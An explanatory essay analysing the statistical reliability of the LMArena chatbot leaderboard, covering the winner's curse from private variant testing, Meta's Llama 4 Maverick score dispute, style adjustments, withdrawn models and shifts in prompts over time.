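Fresh votes reduce the bias in the score, but they also narrow the confidence interval, so the interval takes longer to become reliable than the score does. After 3,000 fresh votes, the 95% interval would still contain the true score only about three quarters of the time. Leaving out the old votes would remove the bias at once but make the score less precise. In this example, the typical error would be 6.3 points using only the fresh votes and 7.3 points using both old and fresh votes. If the variants truly differed by 20 points or so, pooling the votes would be more accurate, because the old votes would add a lot of information and little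 bias.

As LMArena argues, continual testing with new users quickly drives the error to zero for a model that keeps collecting votes. But the error is largest when a company announces its new model, when its score could rest entirely on the votes used to choose it. Before the dispute, LMArena announced a privately tested model's result once the model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. At 2,000 votes, the standard error is 7.8 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would appear about 16 points too high. LMArena responded to this concern by promising to label some new scores as provisional.

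### The disputed simulation

Singh and colleagues also simulated the score gain from testing variants with an average true score of 1200. LMArena objected to a claim that the gain was about 100 points. The revised paper still gives 100 points for 10 variants in one summary, but gives about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text and appendix. The lower figure is better to use because it appears with the description of the simulation and follows from plausible differences between variants.

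If every variant has 3,000 votes, the formula for variants that differ implies that a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a true spread of about 26 points. Only about 3 of the 50 points would be error. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require a spread of about 65 points, so the company's candidates would have to differ widely in quality.

LMArena complained that the original simulation drew scores from a normal distribution of arbitrary width and never used the Bradley-Terry model. The revised text describes a procedure that generates votes and fits scores to them, which addresses the second complaint but not the first. The result still depends mainly on how much the variants differ. The authors chose that spread, and only the companies and LMArena know how far apart real private variants are.

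### The live tests

To get evidence from real voters, Singh and colleagues submitted models to Arena in March 2025. They first entered two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model that can read images, without telling the organisers that they were identical. They used only two copies to avoid taking too much of the volunteers' time. They also compared two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some internal tests.

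The published intervals are enough to test whether each gap is larger than chance would produce. Dividing half the width of a 95% interval by 1.96 gives a model's standard error. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.

| Models | Higher score | Lower score | Gap | Standard error of the gap | Chance of a gap this large without a real difference |
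|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Vision-8B, identical copies | 1069 (±19/23) | 1052 (±21/22) | 17 | 15 | 27% |
| Aya-Vision-32B, different versions | 1097 (±29/25) | 1059 (±18/23) | 38 | 17 | 3% |

The gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise, but it was wide enough for four other models to rank between them on the leaderboard. If the copies' true score lay midway between the two measurements, publishing the higher one would overstate it by 8.5 points. That is close to the 6 points that the formula predicts on average for the better of two copies measured with this precision.

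LMArena replied that the two copies' intervals overlap and that the difference is within the expected noise. It quoted slightly different scores, 1069 (±27) and 1054 (±18/22). With those figures, chance would produce a gap at least as large 38% of the time. This answers any suggestion that Arena measured the copies wrongly, but not the objection to choosing between them. A company that could publish either score would publish 1069, and choosing the higher of two noisy scores in this way produces the winner's curse.

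The gap between the 32B versions is harder to explain by chance, even though their intervals also overlap. The data are consistent with a true gap of about 4 to 72 points. The 3% overstates the evidence, because this was one of two comparisons and either could have produced a striking gap. If the true ratings of a company's variants typically have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best estimate of the true gap is about 28 points instead of 38, since part of a large measured gap is usually luck.

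Nine models ranked between the two versions, so a company that picked one at random would risk placing much lower than a company that saw the votes before choosing. Taken at face value, the gap between the versions implies a spread of about 24 points, similar to the 20 in the earlier example, but a single pair is limited evidence of how much real variants typically differ.

### Choosing a better model and unequal opportunity

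LMArena says that one purpose of a benchmark is to help companies find their best model. If voters really prefer one variant by 38 points and the company releases it, users get a better model and the leaderboard ranks it correctly. LMArena is right about this because, apart from the winner's curse, the published score accurately estimates how the released model does with Arena's voters.

Critics object that companies did not have the same opportunity to test several variants and choose the best. Singh and colleagues simulate two companies, and the one with the weaker set of models ranks first because it alone tests several in private. For example, if company A's variants have an average true score of 1400 and company B's an average of 1420, both with a spread of 20 points, A can still rank first if it tests enough variants and publishes the best while B tests only one.

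| | Company A's expected true score | Company B's expected true score |
|---|---|---|
| A tests 27 variants, B enters one at random | 1438 | 1420 |
| Both test 27 variants | 1438 | 1458 |

In the first row, A's released model is better than B's, so a user who follows the ranking chooses well. But it would be a mistake to conclude that A develops better models, because B's candidates were equally varied and generally stronger. B just had no votes to help it choose among them. In practice B would use its own tests to choose, so the difference would be smaller than in the table. The votes would still give A an advantage, because they directly measure what Arena's voters like.

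That 38-point advantage holds for Arena's users and their prompts, but it may not carry over to other uses. A variant can win votes with an agreeable tone or generous formatting without being any better at a company's accounting or a student's homework. Singh and colleagues worry that a company will release the candidate with a clear lead on the leaderboard, even when a different one does better on the company's other tests.

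The two sides also disagree about who could take part. LMArena says that any developer may submit as many public and private variants as the platform can handle, and that larger companies submit more models because they develop more. It published its policy on unreleased models on 1 March 2024. It also reported that it had helped Cohere test nine private models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for companies such as OpenAI and xAI.

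The figure for Cohere is little evidence of whether other developers knew they could test multiple variants, because Cohere learned of the option only after asking the organisers and submitted at least some of these models to study the practice. In its reply, LMArena promised that a future version of its policy would state explicitly that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier version had not made this clear. An equal right to test is of limited use to developers who have not heard of it, and a small lab that has heard of it may not have 27 candidates to submit.

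Willison was surprised by the scale of the testing and thought it resembled a classic case of gaming a leaderboard. The calculations for Meta's 27 variants support a narrower criticism. Private selection may have given Meta a large real advantage over rivals that entered one model. It may also have added an error to the first published score. With 3,000 votes per variant, that error would be about 4 points if the spread was 20 points and about 13 if it was zero. The scores needed to work out how much Meta gained from each effect remain private.

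### Luck at the top without private testing

The winner's curse would affect a leaderboard even if each company submitted only one model and every score was published. Suppose ten companies have equally strong models, and each score has a standard error of 5 points. The first-place model's score will be about 8 points too high on average, because the model with the luckiest score ranks first.

Xu and colleagues measured this effect on 14 benchmarks with fixed sets of tasks. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, tests whether AI systems can fix 500 real software problems. Two of the 173 systems on their list tied for first, each solving 79.2% of the problems. The researchers estimated that luck accounted for 0.9 percentage points of this and corrected the score to 78.3%. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across all 14 benchmarks,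 the corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

Their method repeatedly draws a random subset of the benchmark's tasks, ranks all the systems on it and compares the winner's score there with its score on the full set. The winner usually scores higher on the subset because luck helped it win there. The method then scales this excess to estimate how much luck inflates the top score on the full benchmark, where luck plays a smaller role. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked the systems on half of the tasks and measured the winner again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 percentage points.

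The second half works like fresh votes because it played no part in choosing the winner. But the method needs results for every candidate, so it can correct for competition among the systems on the public list but not for variants that a company tested and never made public. Arena would also need a version that resamples votes instead of tasks, because its models do not all answer the same prompts.

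### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Outsiders do not know how many variants a company tested, so they cannot tell how many points to subtract from its score. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead ask how many hidden variants a company could have tested before its published lead over a rival stopped being convincing evidence.

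Yang and Chen start by assuming that none of the company's variants is truly better than the rival. Under that assumption, a large lead by luck is most likely when all the variants are exactly as good as the rival. For that case, they calculate how often the best variant would lead by a given margin, and their test requires a margin that would occur by chance at most 5% of the time.

The answer depends on whether the variants' errors are correlated. On a benchmark with fixed questions, all variants answer the same ones, so a set of questions that happens to suit one variant will usually suit the others too. Testing several variants is then less likely to produce a lucky outlier than the same number of independent tries. Under the correlations that Yang and Chen used as illustrations, 27 variants were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent tries.

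Arena lacks this protection because each variant's score comes from different votes. Yang and Chen fitted the Bradley-Terry model to 135,632 Arena votes on 52 models and found almost no correlation between the errors of models from the same company. The five pairs they checked had correlations between −0.05 and −0.02, partly because of how the fit fixes the scale. Private testing therefore inflates scores more on Arena than it would on a fixed benchmark of equal precision.

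The table below converts their thresholds into points, assuming uncorrelated errors and 3,000 votes each for the published model and its rival. These vote counts give the gap a standard error of about 9 points.

| Variants tested, including the published one | Lead needed, in standard errors | Lead needed, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 15 |
| 10 | 2.45 | 22 |
| 27 | 2.73 | 24 |
| 100 | 3.05 | 27 |

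A lead that passes the test shows that at least one of the company's variants is better than the rival. That variant may not be the one the company published, although it probably is if the lead is large. The test also covers only a fixed set of candidates, so it does not apply if a company uses the votes on one batch of variants to design the next, as a developer would want to do.

In the Arena data, the gap between first and second place was 2.47 standard errors. That gap would be convincing if the company had tested one model, barely convincing if it had tested 10, and unconvincing if it had tested 27. This is only an illustration, because the top two models were a preview and a final version from the same company. Another gap near the top, of 3.9 standard errors, remained convincing after every correction.

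Most leads are too small to be statistically convincing, even before accounting for hidden variants. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, an older ranking based on fixed tests, Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers. In 391 of them, the higher model's lead was not statistically convincing even if its developer had tested no other variants. The 7-point lead at the top of Arena's list in November 2026 was also unconvincing. The leading model's standard error was about 5 points, which alone would have required a lead of more than 8.

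## Llama 4 Maverick: a score for a model that was not released

In April 2025, Meta published the Arena score of one version of Llama 4 Maverick and released a different version. When a company instead tests several private variants and releases the highest-scoring one, luck inflates the published score a little, but the score is still that of the released model.

### From the announcement to the retest

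Meta announced its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. It offered two of them, Scout and Maverick, as open weights, so people could download the trained models and run them on their own computers. In the main points at the top of *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta cited Maverick's ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". Two points further down, it invited readers to download Maverick. The score put the experimental version in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

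The phrase "experimental chat version" was easy to miss. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison first wrote that Maverick was in second place, then added a correction saying that the ranked model was not the one Meta had released. Readers who noticed the word "experimental" could still have thought that the model was available to use. Google had used the same label for two Gemini models that led the leaderboard in November 2024, and Willison reported at the time that developers could use the second as soon as Google announced it.

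By 7 April, several testers had reported that Maverick performed differently on Arena than elsewhere, even with the instructions Meta recommended, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the released version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that users had seen on Arena. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that the tested version was described as "optimized for conversationality", and that nobody outside Meta knew how much difference this made.

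LMArena responded on 8 April with a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. LMArena identified the tested model as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental and said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. It also said that Meta had interpreted LMArena's policy differently from what LMArena expected of developers. LMArena published more than 2,000 votes on the experimental version, promised to test the released one and said it was updating its rules.

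The released version was on the leaderboard within days. TechEdt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who pointed out on 11 April that it was in 32nd place. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* reports that it ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| | Experimental version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
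| Name on Arena | Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental | Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct |
| Available for download in April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Arena rank in April 2025 | 2nd | 32nd |
| Arena score in Meta's announcement | 1417 | None |

LMArena shared responsibility for the confusion, because it had put the experimental version on its public list. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, calls the statement of 8 April a "pseudo-apology" for letting this happen. Three weeks later, LMArena defended its handling of private variants by saying, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly," although this had not been true of Maverick.

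### Why more votes would not have helped

Nobody has shown that LMArena miscounted the votes. As far as anyone knows, 1417 was a fair estimate of how well the experimental version did with Arena's voters. The problem arises when a reader takes it as the score of the model that Meta released. The error is then

1417 − true score of released version = (true score of experimental version − true score of released version) + sampling error

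More votes on the experimental version shrink only the last term. If that version was truly 100 points stronger than the released version, its score would overstate the released version's strength by about 100 points, however many people voted.

Collecting new votes removes the winner's curse, but new votes on the experimental Maverick would still have produced a score for a different model from the one people could download. This mismatch can also cause a larger error than the winner's curse, which added about 13 points in the earlier example of 27 identical variants. The scores of two different models can differ by much more.

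Better statistical methods would not have helped either. Adjusting for opponents, reweighting pairs and modelling ties all rely on a record that identifies the models in each vote by name. If people use one name for two models, these methods cannot separate their results. Scoring the released version required collecting votes on it, as LMArena then did.

Those votes also need a separate entry. If LMArena had switched models but kept the name "Llama 4 Maverick", the fit would have pooled the votes for both versions. In the example with a gap of 100 points, 3,000 votes on each version would have given a single score about 50 points too low for the stronger version and 50 points too high for the weaker one.

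Because Meta had released Maverick's weights, anyone could run the model and compare its answers with those on Arena. This check is harder for a model available only through its developer's service, since the developer can change what runs there. Singh and colleagues warn that there is no guarantee that a model on the leaderboard matches the one offered through the developer's public interface, and cite Maverick as their example.

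A model can also change after its test. In late March 2025, an update to OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o reached second place on Arena. Unlike the experimental Maverick, this version was available to developers when its score appeared, under the name "chatgpt-4o-latest". But Willison noted that OpenAI tended to change the model behind that name without warning. A developer who chose it for its rank could end up using a different model after the next update. OpenAI said it planned to bring the improvements to a dated version within weeks.

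Naming the tested model precisely prevents much of this confusion. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of what Meta and its partners published about the models, advises researchers to name the exact set of files they tested and, ideally, its revision. Even the released Maverick came in two forms, one of them compressed to run on less hardware. The survey treats the 1417 score as a marketing claim, separate from the test results Meta reported for the released models.

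### What the votes showed about style

LMArena published the votes along with the users' prompts, both answers and each user's choice. The Decoder found that the experimental version consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons, and took this as a sign that Meta had tuned it for the leaderboard. The article gave no average lengths or emoticon counts.

A sample of 2,000 votes is large enough to estimate a win rate to within about 2 percentage points. But LMArena was only just adding the released version when it published the sample, so these votes could not be used to compare the two versions. The style of the winning answers also does not show why they won. A long answer might win because it looks thorough or because it contains more useful information.

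Arena had already been trying to separate style from content. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the team adjusted scores for the length of answers and for their use of Markdown, the simple code that chatbots use for headings, lists and bold type. The method adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

ln(odds of i over j) = (sᵢ − sⱼ)/173.7 + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x measures how much the two answers differ in one feature of style, such as length. The fit estimates each β and the scores together from all the votes. When two answers have the same style, every x is zero and only the scores matter. An adjusted score estimates how a model would do if its answers had the same length and formatting as its opponents'.

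After adjustment for style, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth, and its score fell from 1417 to 1307. The adjusted scores come from a separate fit in which other models' scores change too, so the 110-point difference does not measure the effect of style. It is safer to compare the model's rank on the two lists.

Later in April, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and the tone of each answer to the formula. A Google Gemini model sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. The experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in the adjusted ranking, while Anthropic's more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. A positive coefficient in the table means that answers with more of a feature tended to win more votes, with the other features and the models' scores held equal.

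| Feature | Coefficient (β) |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 |
| Headings | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.020 |
| Bold type | 0.014 |
| Emojis | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |

Length had by far the largest coefficient, while the one for emojis was close to zero. So although emojis were the most visible difference between the two Mavericks, there is little reason to think that they won votes by themselves. The longer answers and cheerful tone that came with them are more likely explanations. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes before any adjustment, although this could be partly because better models are also more cheerful. LMArena gives a similar warning, since it did not vary the tone of answers in an experiment.

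Length and formatting probably do not explain the whole gap between the two versions. Adjusting for them moved the experimental version down three places, while the released version ranked 30 places lower. The comparison is rough, partly because the adjustment uses the average effect of style across all models and prompts. Meta's tuning could also have changed other things that voters liked, including the content of the answers. Testing this would require giving both versions the same prompts and having voters compare the answers.

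Even a perfect style adjustment would not have solved the original problem. It would have better estimated the experimental version's appeal apart from its style, but people could download only a different version.

### The released version on other tests

The 32nd place does not show that the released Maverick was a poor model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave it 49 points on an index of seven tests, just below GPT-4o's 50 and above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company later raised the score to 50 after deciding to count correct multiple-choice answers written in a slightly different form. *Llama 4 Maverick*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, placed the model 15th of the 101 that Epoch AI was tracking at the time of release.

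Maverick did much worse on a test that asked questions about long stories. When the stories were 120,000 tokens (word fragments) long, it answered 28.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These tests and Arena's votes measure different abilities, so the test results do not contradict the low Arena rank. The Decoder also cautioned against reading too much into that rank, because many models had similar scores and some older ones ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The retest shows that the released version was much less popular with Arena's voters than the version Meta had advertised.

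### What people at Meta said

In April 2025, Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said that reports about Llama 4 were uneven because Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready, and companies running them needed several days to get their software working properly. Such problems could explain why the released version performed differently from one service to another. But they are not needed to explain the difference between the experimental and released versions on Arena, because Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for conversation.

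Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was more direct in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Mark Zuckerberg*, 29 April). Patel said the released Maverick was by then in 35th place. Zuckerberg replied that it had been "relatively easy for our team to tune a version" that could rank near the top, and that the released model had "no tuning for that at all".

He also said that trying too hard to do well on such benchmarks had led Meta astray, because the effort had not produced the best or most used version of the company's assistant. This may be why Meta did not release the higher-scoring version, but it does not explain why Meta used that score to promote Maverick.

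In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit", as quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him at greater length, including his statement that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun said that Zuckerberg was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved. *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’* (Small, 2026) also reports his claim that Zuckerberg then sidelined Meta's whole generative AI organisation.

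Meta's own announcement supports part of LeCun's account. Meta used the experimental version for the Arena score, but the test results it published with the download were for the released version. In the quoted remarks, LeCun does not name any other benchmark for which Meta switched models, so it remains an allegation that Meta did this more widely. LeCun was a senior insider, but Al-Dahle was in charge of generative AI, and LeCun gave the interview while leaving the company and criticising his new boss.

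It is also unproven that Meta meant to mislead anyone. The company disclosed that the score belonged to an experimental version, but even an expert reader overlooked the disclosure. Some critics made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the questions used to test it. Al-Dahle called this "simply not true". LeCun's quoted remarks do not support the accusation either, since Meta could use different models for different benchmarks without training any of them on the questions.

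## What happens when models are withdrawn

LMArena could retest Maverick because the released version was still available, but most models on a leaderboard eventually stop appearing in new votes. The votes already cast on them still count, and LMArena notes that results against withdrawn models help to measure the models that remain.

Withdrawing a model can harm a ranking in two ways. The model is never matched against later models, so it can only be compared with them indirectly, through other models, which is less precise. Its votes also come only from old prompts, while the remaining models go on to answer new ones.

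### How many models stopped getting votes

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models averaged ten or fewer votes between 3 March and 23 April 2025. LMArena's code listed only 47 models as withdrawn. If that average is per day, some of the 205 could still have gained as many as 520 votes over those 52 days.

The audit describes all 205 models as "silently deprecated", but its percentages suggest a lower number. The breakdown by licence adds up to 205 only if it includes models on the official list. Excluding those leaves about 167 withdrawn without notice, which also fits the statement that 64% of the silently withdrawn models were open.

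By the audit's count, the platform had withdrawn 80% of proprietary models, about 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones, whose licences also allow free reuse. If licence made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large between proprietary and open models about 6% of the time. Notice differed much more, with about 30% of proprietary models on the official list, compared with about 2% of open-weight models. One likely reason is that a proprietary model disappears when its company switches off the service, while an open-weight model can disappear gradually without any such event.

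Some models may have stopped receiving votes without anyone deciding to remove them. LMArena gave extra traffic to new models and the top ten, and private variants counted as new. Daily votes were limited, so each extra variant left fewer for older models.

### An ambiguous policy

Under the policy at the time, LMArena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" if more than three companies offered better models at the same price or less. Singh and colleagues objected that outsiders could not check decisions against this rule. It was unclear whether a model had to meet both conditions, which few would, or only one, in which case a company could make its own older model eligible for removal by releasing two successors. The policy also did not define a series or specify how large a lead made a model "strictly better" or which prices counted, although many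 of the models were free to use on the platform and their prices elsewhere varied between hosts.

LMArena replied that it would explain more clearly how it retires models and mark the retired ones. It did not answer the audit's two statistical arguments, about missing links and changing prompts. LMArena then promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to publish a list of models retired from 15 June 2025 onwards.

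Arena's criteria for withdrawing models have become looser. In the version of 30 April 2026, its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives three examples of grounds for withdrawal: the model is no longer publicly accessible, its series has a newer model, or "multiple" companies offer cheaper and strictly better ones. It no longer includes the threshold of 3,000 votes. Outsiders can now see which models Arena has withdrawn, but the looser criteria make those decisions harder to check.

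### Longer chains between models

Suppose A and C never met, but both met B. The estimated gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If different votes determine the two gaps, their errors are independent and the variances add:

variance of (A − C) = variance of (A − B) + variance of (B − C)

With 400 votes between two evenly matched models, the standard error of their rating difference is 347/√400, or about 17 points. Across a chain of k such links, it is 17.4 × √k, which is about 25 points for two links and 55 for ten. Comparing the two ends of a ten-link chain as precisely as two models with 400 direct votes would take 4,000 votes on every link.

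Adding separate routes between two models reduces the error in their estimated rating gap. If A and C share k opponents instead of one, the fit averages k estimates of the gap, and the standard error falls by a factor of √k. With 25 shared opponents and 400 votes per link, the standard error is about 5 points. Withdrawing one model therefore adds little error when many others connect the same parts of the comparison graph.

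Singh and colleagues simulated how missing comparisons affect a ranking, using seven models with true scores of 1450, 1390, 1250, 1200, 1150, 1101 and 1000. They generated 2,000 votes for each of two sets of allowed matchups. The fitted ranking matched the true order when every pair was allowed, but it misplaced the bottom four models when each model could be paired with only some of the others.

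They describe the second graph as both sparse and disconnected, which are different problems. If the seven models formed a simple chain of neighbours, each link would get about 333 votes and have a standard error of 19 points, so the votes would reverse two neighbours 50 points apart only about once in 200 tries. Sparsity alone would therefore rarely misplace four of the seven models. The simulated graph had probably split into separate groups, or it relied on lopsided matches, which are less informative.

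Splitting models into groups that never meet distorts rankings far more than connecting them through a long chain of matchups. If the top three models never met the bottom four, software that adds a small penalty to keep scores finite would give both groups the same average. The best model in the lower group would then get the same score as the best model overall, despite being 250 points weaker. Collecting more votes within each group would not correct this.

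### How well connected Arena's votes are

Arena's graph was far from splitting into disconnected groups when researchers last measured it on released votes. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* reports that, among 129 models, 3,455 pairs had met by September 2024, which is 42% of all possible pairs and an average of 54 opponents per model. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, counted only models whose versions never changed. Among 106 such models, 2,231 pairs had met by August 2024, or 40% of the possible pairs, with an average of 565 votes per pair.

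Withdrawing a model also leaves a connected graph connected, as long as the fit keeps old votes. A new model joins the graph once it is compared with any model that is still active. In spring 2025, 38 of the 243 public models were still active by the audit's measure. The graph could split if the platform deleted old votes or replaced all its active models at once. Small category leaderboards are at greater risk because they have fewer votes per pair.

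These averages don't show the gap between generations. Chen and colleagues found that the typical vote compared two models that met over only about two months. By August 2024, models rated above every model from May 2023 made up 80% of appearances. Comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026 therefore requires a chain of matchups through several generations in between. The published confidence intervals do include the extra uncertainty, because the fit calculates them from the matchups that took place.

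Misspecification along such a chain would not appear there. Arena may withdraw a model when a newer version arrives, so votes between successive versions are a likely link between older and newer generations. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry predicts. At that rate, a true gap of 20 points would appear as about 27 in direct votes, and a chain of five such steps would turn a true gap of 100 points into 137. Arena's many other links between models should reduce this error, but by less if few models from other companies stayed active for long.

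### Old votes on a changed test

Changes in prompts over time are a more serious problem because they can bias a score even in a well-connected graph. Singh and colleagues found that the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The Russian share rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024, while the Chinese share rose from 5–7% in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, then fell to 6.2% by January 2025. The figures after August 2024 come from prompts that Arena sent to Cohere's models. Those prompts should be fairly representative, since users do not know which models will answer.

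A withdrawn model keeps a score based on the prompts of its time. If the share of one type of prompt changes after it leaves, the score it should have changes by roughly

change in share × (score on that type − score on the others)

Suppose a model is 50 points stronger, relative to its rivals, in other languages than in English. The rise in the share of non-English prompts from 23.9% to 43.5% would then increase its overall relative strength by about 10 points. If the model stayed active, its rating would gradually reflect this as new votes came in. If it was withdrawn in April 2023, its rating would remain about 10 points too low for the prompts of January 2025, and its confidence interval would not account for the error.

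Language is a plausible source of such errors. Moondra and colleagues found that rankings fitted to a single language predicted votes in that language much better than the overall ranking did, while rankings fitted to a single task, such as programming, predicted votes on that task only slightly better. They tested the rankings on the same votes they used to fit them, which makes rankings based on few votes look more accurate than they are. Still, a change in languages seems more likely to alter Arena's ranking than a change in tasks.

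### The four-model simulation

Singh and colleagues simulated the withdrawal of a model while the mix of prompts changed, using four models and two kinds of task. Most of the first 1,000 votes concerned Task 1, and the next 1,000 shifted towards Task 2. They kept all four models to the end in one scenario and withdrew model D after the first 1,000 votes in the other. The table gives the win probabilities they chose, with ties counted as half a win.

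| Pair | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 45% | 60% |
| A beats C | 40% | 60% |
| A beats D | 60% | 80% |
| B beats C | 70% | 60% |
| B beats D | 90% | 20% |
| C beats D | 70% | 10% |

D is the weakest model on Task 1 but easily beats B and C on Task 2. When D was withdrawn early, A and D ranked lower than in the first scenario, and B and C ranked higher.

A simplified version of the simulation shows why. Suppose the first half of the votes uses only Task 1, the second half uses only Task 2, and all available pairs meet equally often. The Bradley-Terry fit then gives the following expected scores, in points above or below the four models' average.

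| Model | All four stay | D leaves halfway | Task 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +40 | +52 | +94 |
| B | +31 | +74 | −56 |
| C | −44 | +6 | −114 |
| D | −26 | −133 | +75 |

All four models change rank when D is withdrawn, in the directions that Singh and colleagues report. D's score drops sharply because D is never compared on Task 2, where it would have done well. B overtakes A because B keeps its 90% win rate against D and is never matched with D on Task 2, where B would usually lose.

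Singh and colleagues treat the ranking with all four models as the true one. But that ranking averages over both tasks, and by the end users are asking only for Task 2. D is the second-best model on Task 2, yet it ranks third even when it stays. Keeping every model active makes the comparison fair over the whole period, but the ranking can still differ from how the models do on current prompts. The right ranking depends on whether readers want to know how models did over the whole period or how they do on today's prompts.

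The change of order also depends heavily on the chosen probabilities. If every win probability changed an eighth less between the two tasks, the order would be B, A, C, D whether D left or not, though D's score would still fall by about 90 points. With the original probabilities, A leads B by only 9 points when all four models stay. With 2,000 votes, that gap has a standard error of about 13, so B would finish ahead by chance in about a quarter of runs.

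The shift between tasks is far larger than anything measured on Arena. B goes from 382 points ahead of D on Task 1 to 241 points behind on Task 2, a swing of 623 points. The prompts also change almost entirely between tasks, whereas Arena's share of non-English prompts rose by about 20 percentage points in 21 months.

Using only four models exaggerates the error in the remaining models' scores, because D is one of just three opponents for each of them. If D accounted for 1% of B's votes, its outdated results would raise B's score by at most 3 or 4 points. Having more models would not make D's own score more accurate, because all of D's votes would still come from the old task. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence that withdrawn models have outdated scores than that withdrawals reorder the top of the list.

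Giving less weight to pairs that meet often does not solve the problem, although Arena says it keeps its scores "unbiased" whatever the sampling probabilities. In the simplified simulation, giving every pair equal total weight would increase B's false lead over A from 22 points to 56, because D's few old results would count for more. No weighting can supply the missing votes on Task 2.

### Evidence of change in real votes

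Chen and colleagues tested whether voters' judgements of unchanged models shifted over time. They used 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and compared results for the same pair of models at different dates. From January to August 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, and the data rule out a total change of more than about 2 percentage points. In 2023 the share had fallen by as much as 9 points, but few people voted then and only a few early models were available.

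The 2024 result is reassuring about the ranking as a whole but less informative about individual models, because the measure averages over all pairs. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, some models' gains against their rivals could cancel out other models' losses.

They did find a large change in "both are bad" votes, whose share rose by 1.7 percentage points a month for the same pairs of models. The increase persisted after they adjusted for the type and language of the prompts, and it appeared even among votes from the same network address. They conclude that users became harder to please as better models arrived.

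Scores can change when voters become stricter, even if they still prefer the same models. In their own ratings, Chen and colleagues count a "both are bad" vote as a tie, which gives each model half a win. Suppose the stronger of two models wins two thirds of the decisive votes, meaning those that pick a winner. If decisive votes fall from 70% to 56% of all votes, about the size of the drop in 2024, the measured gap shrinks from 83 points to 66. Two models withdrawn before the change would keep the 83-point gap.

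In one case outside Arena, old results preserved an outdated ranking. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares 19 models on a dataset of research papers from different years. Ranking the models by their average performance in past years puts Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct first in all 11 years tested, although Qwen3-32B-thinking performed best in 10 of them.

A platform could avoid outdated scores by using only recent votes. Arena did this for one model in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four specialised leaderboards from votes cast since the start of that month. Fable 5 could collect new votes, but a withdrawn model cannot, so it would be left without a score. Discarding old votes across the whole leaderboard would remove the bias from old prompts, but it would also remove the links between generations of models and bring back the problem of a sparse graph.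 Arena could instead collect new votes on some withdrawn open-weight models, because their files remain available, but not on a proprietary model that its company has switched off.

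## Unequal traffic: precision and access to data

Withdrawn models get no new votes, and traffic varies widely among active ones. Models with more traffic have more precise scores. Their developers also see more of the prompts that people type on Arena, which they can use for training.

### Who gets the votes

Singh and colleagues estimated sampling rates from the comparisons their script collected between January and March 2025. For each company, they found the highest share of a day's comparisons that any single one of its models appeared in.

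| Company | Highest daily sampling rate |
|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI | 34% |
| xAI | 22% |
| Meta | 17.9% |
| Reka | 3.3% |

Every comparison involves two models, so the sampling rates of all models add up to 200%. An even split among the 38 public models still active that spring would give each about 5%, or less if private variants are counted. The most-sampled Google and OpenAI models therefore had more than six times an even share on their peak days.

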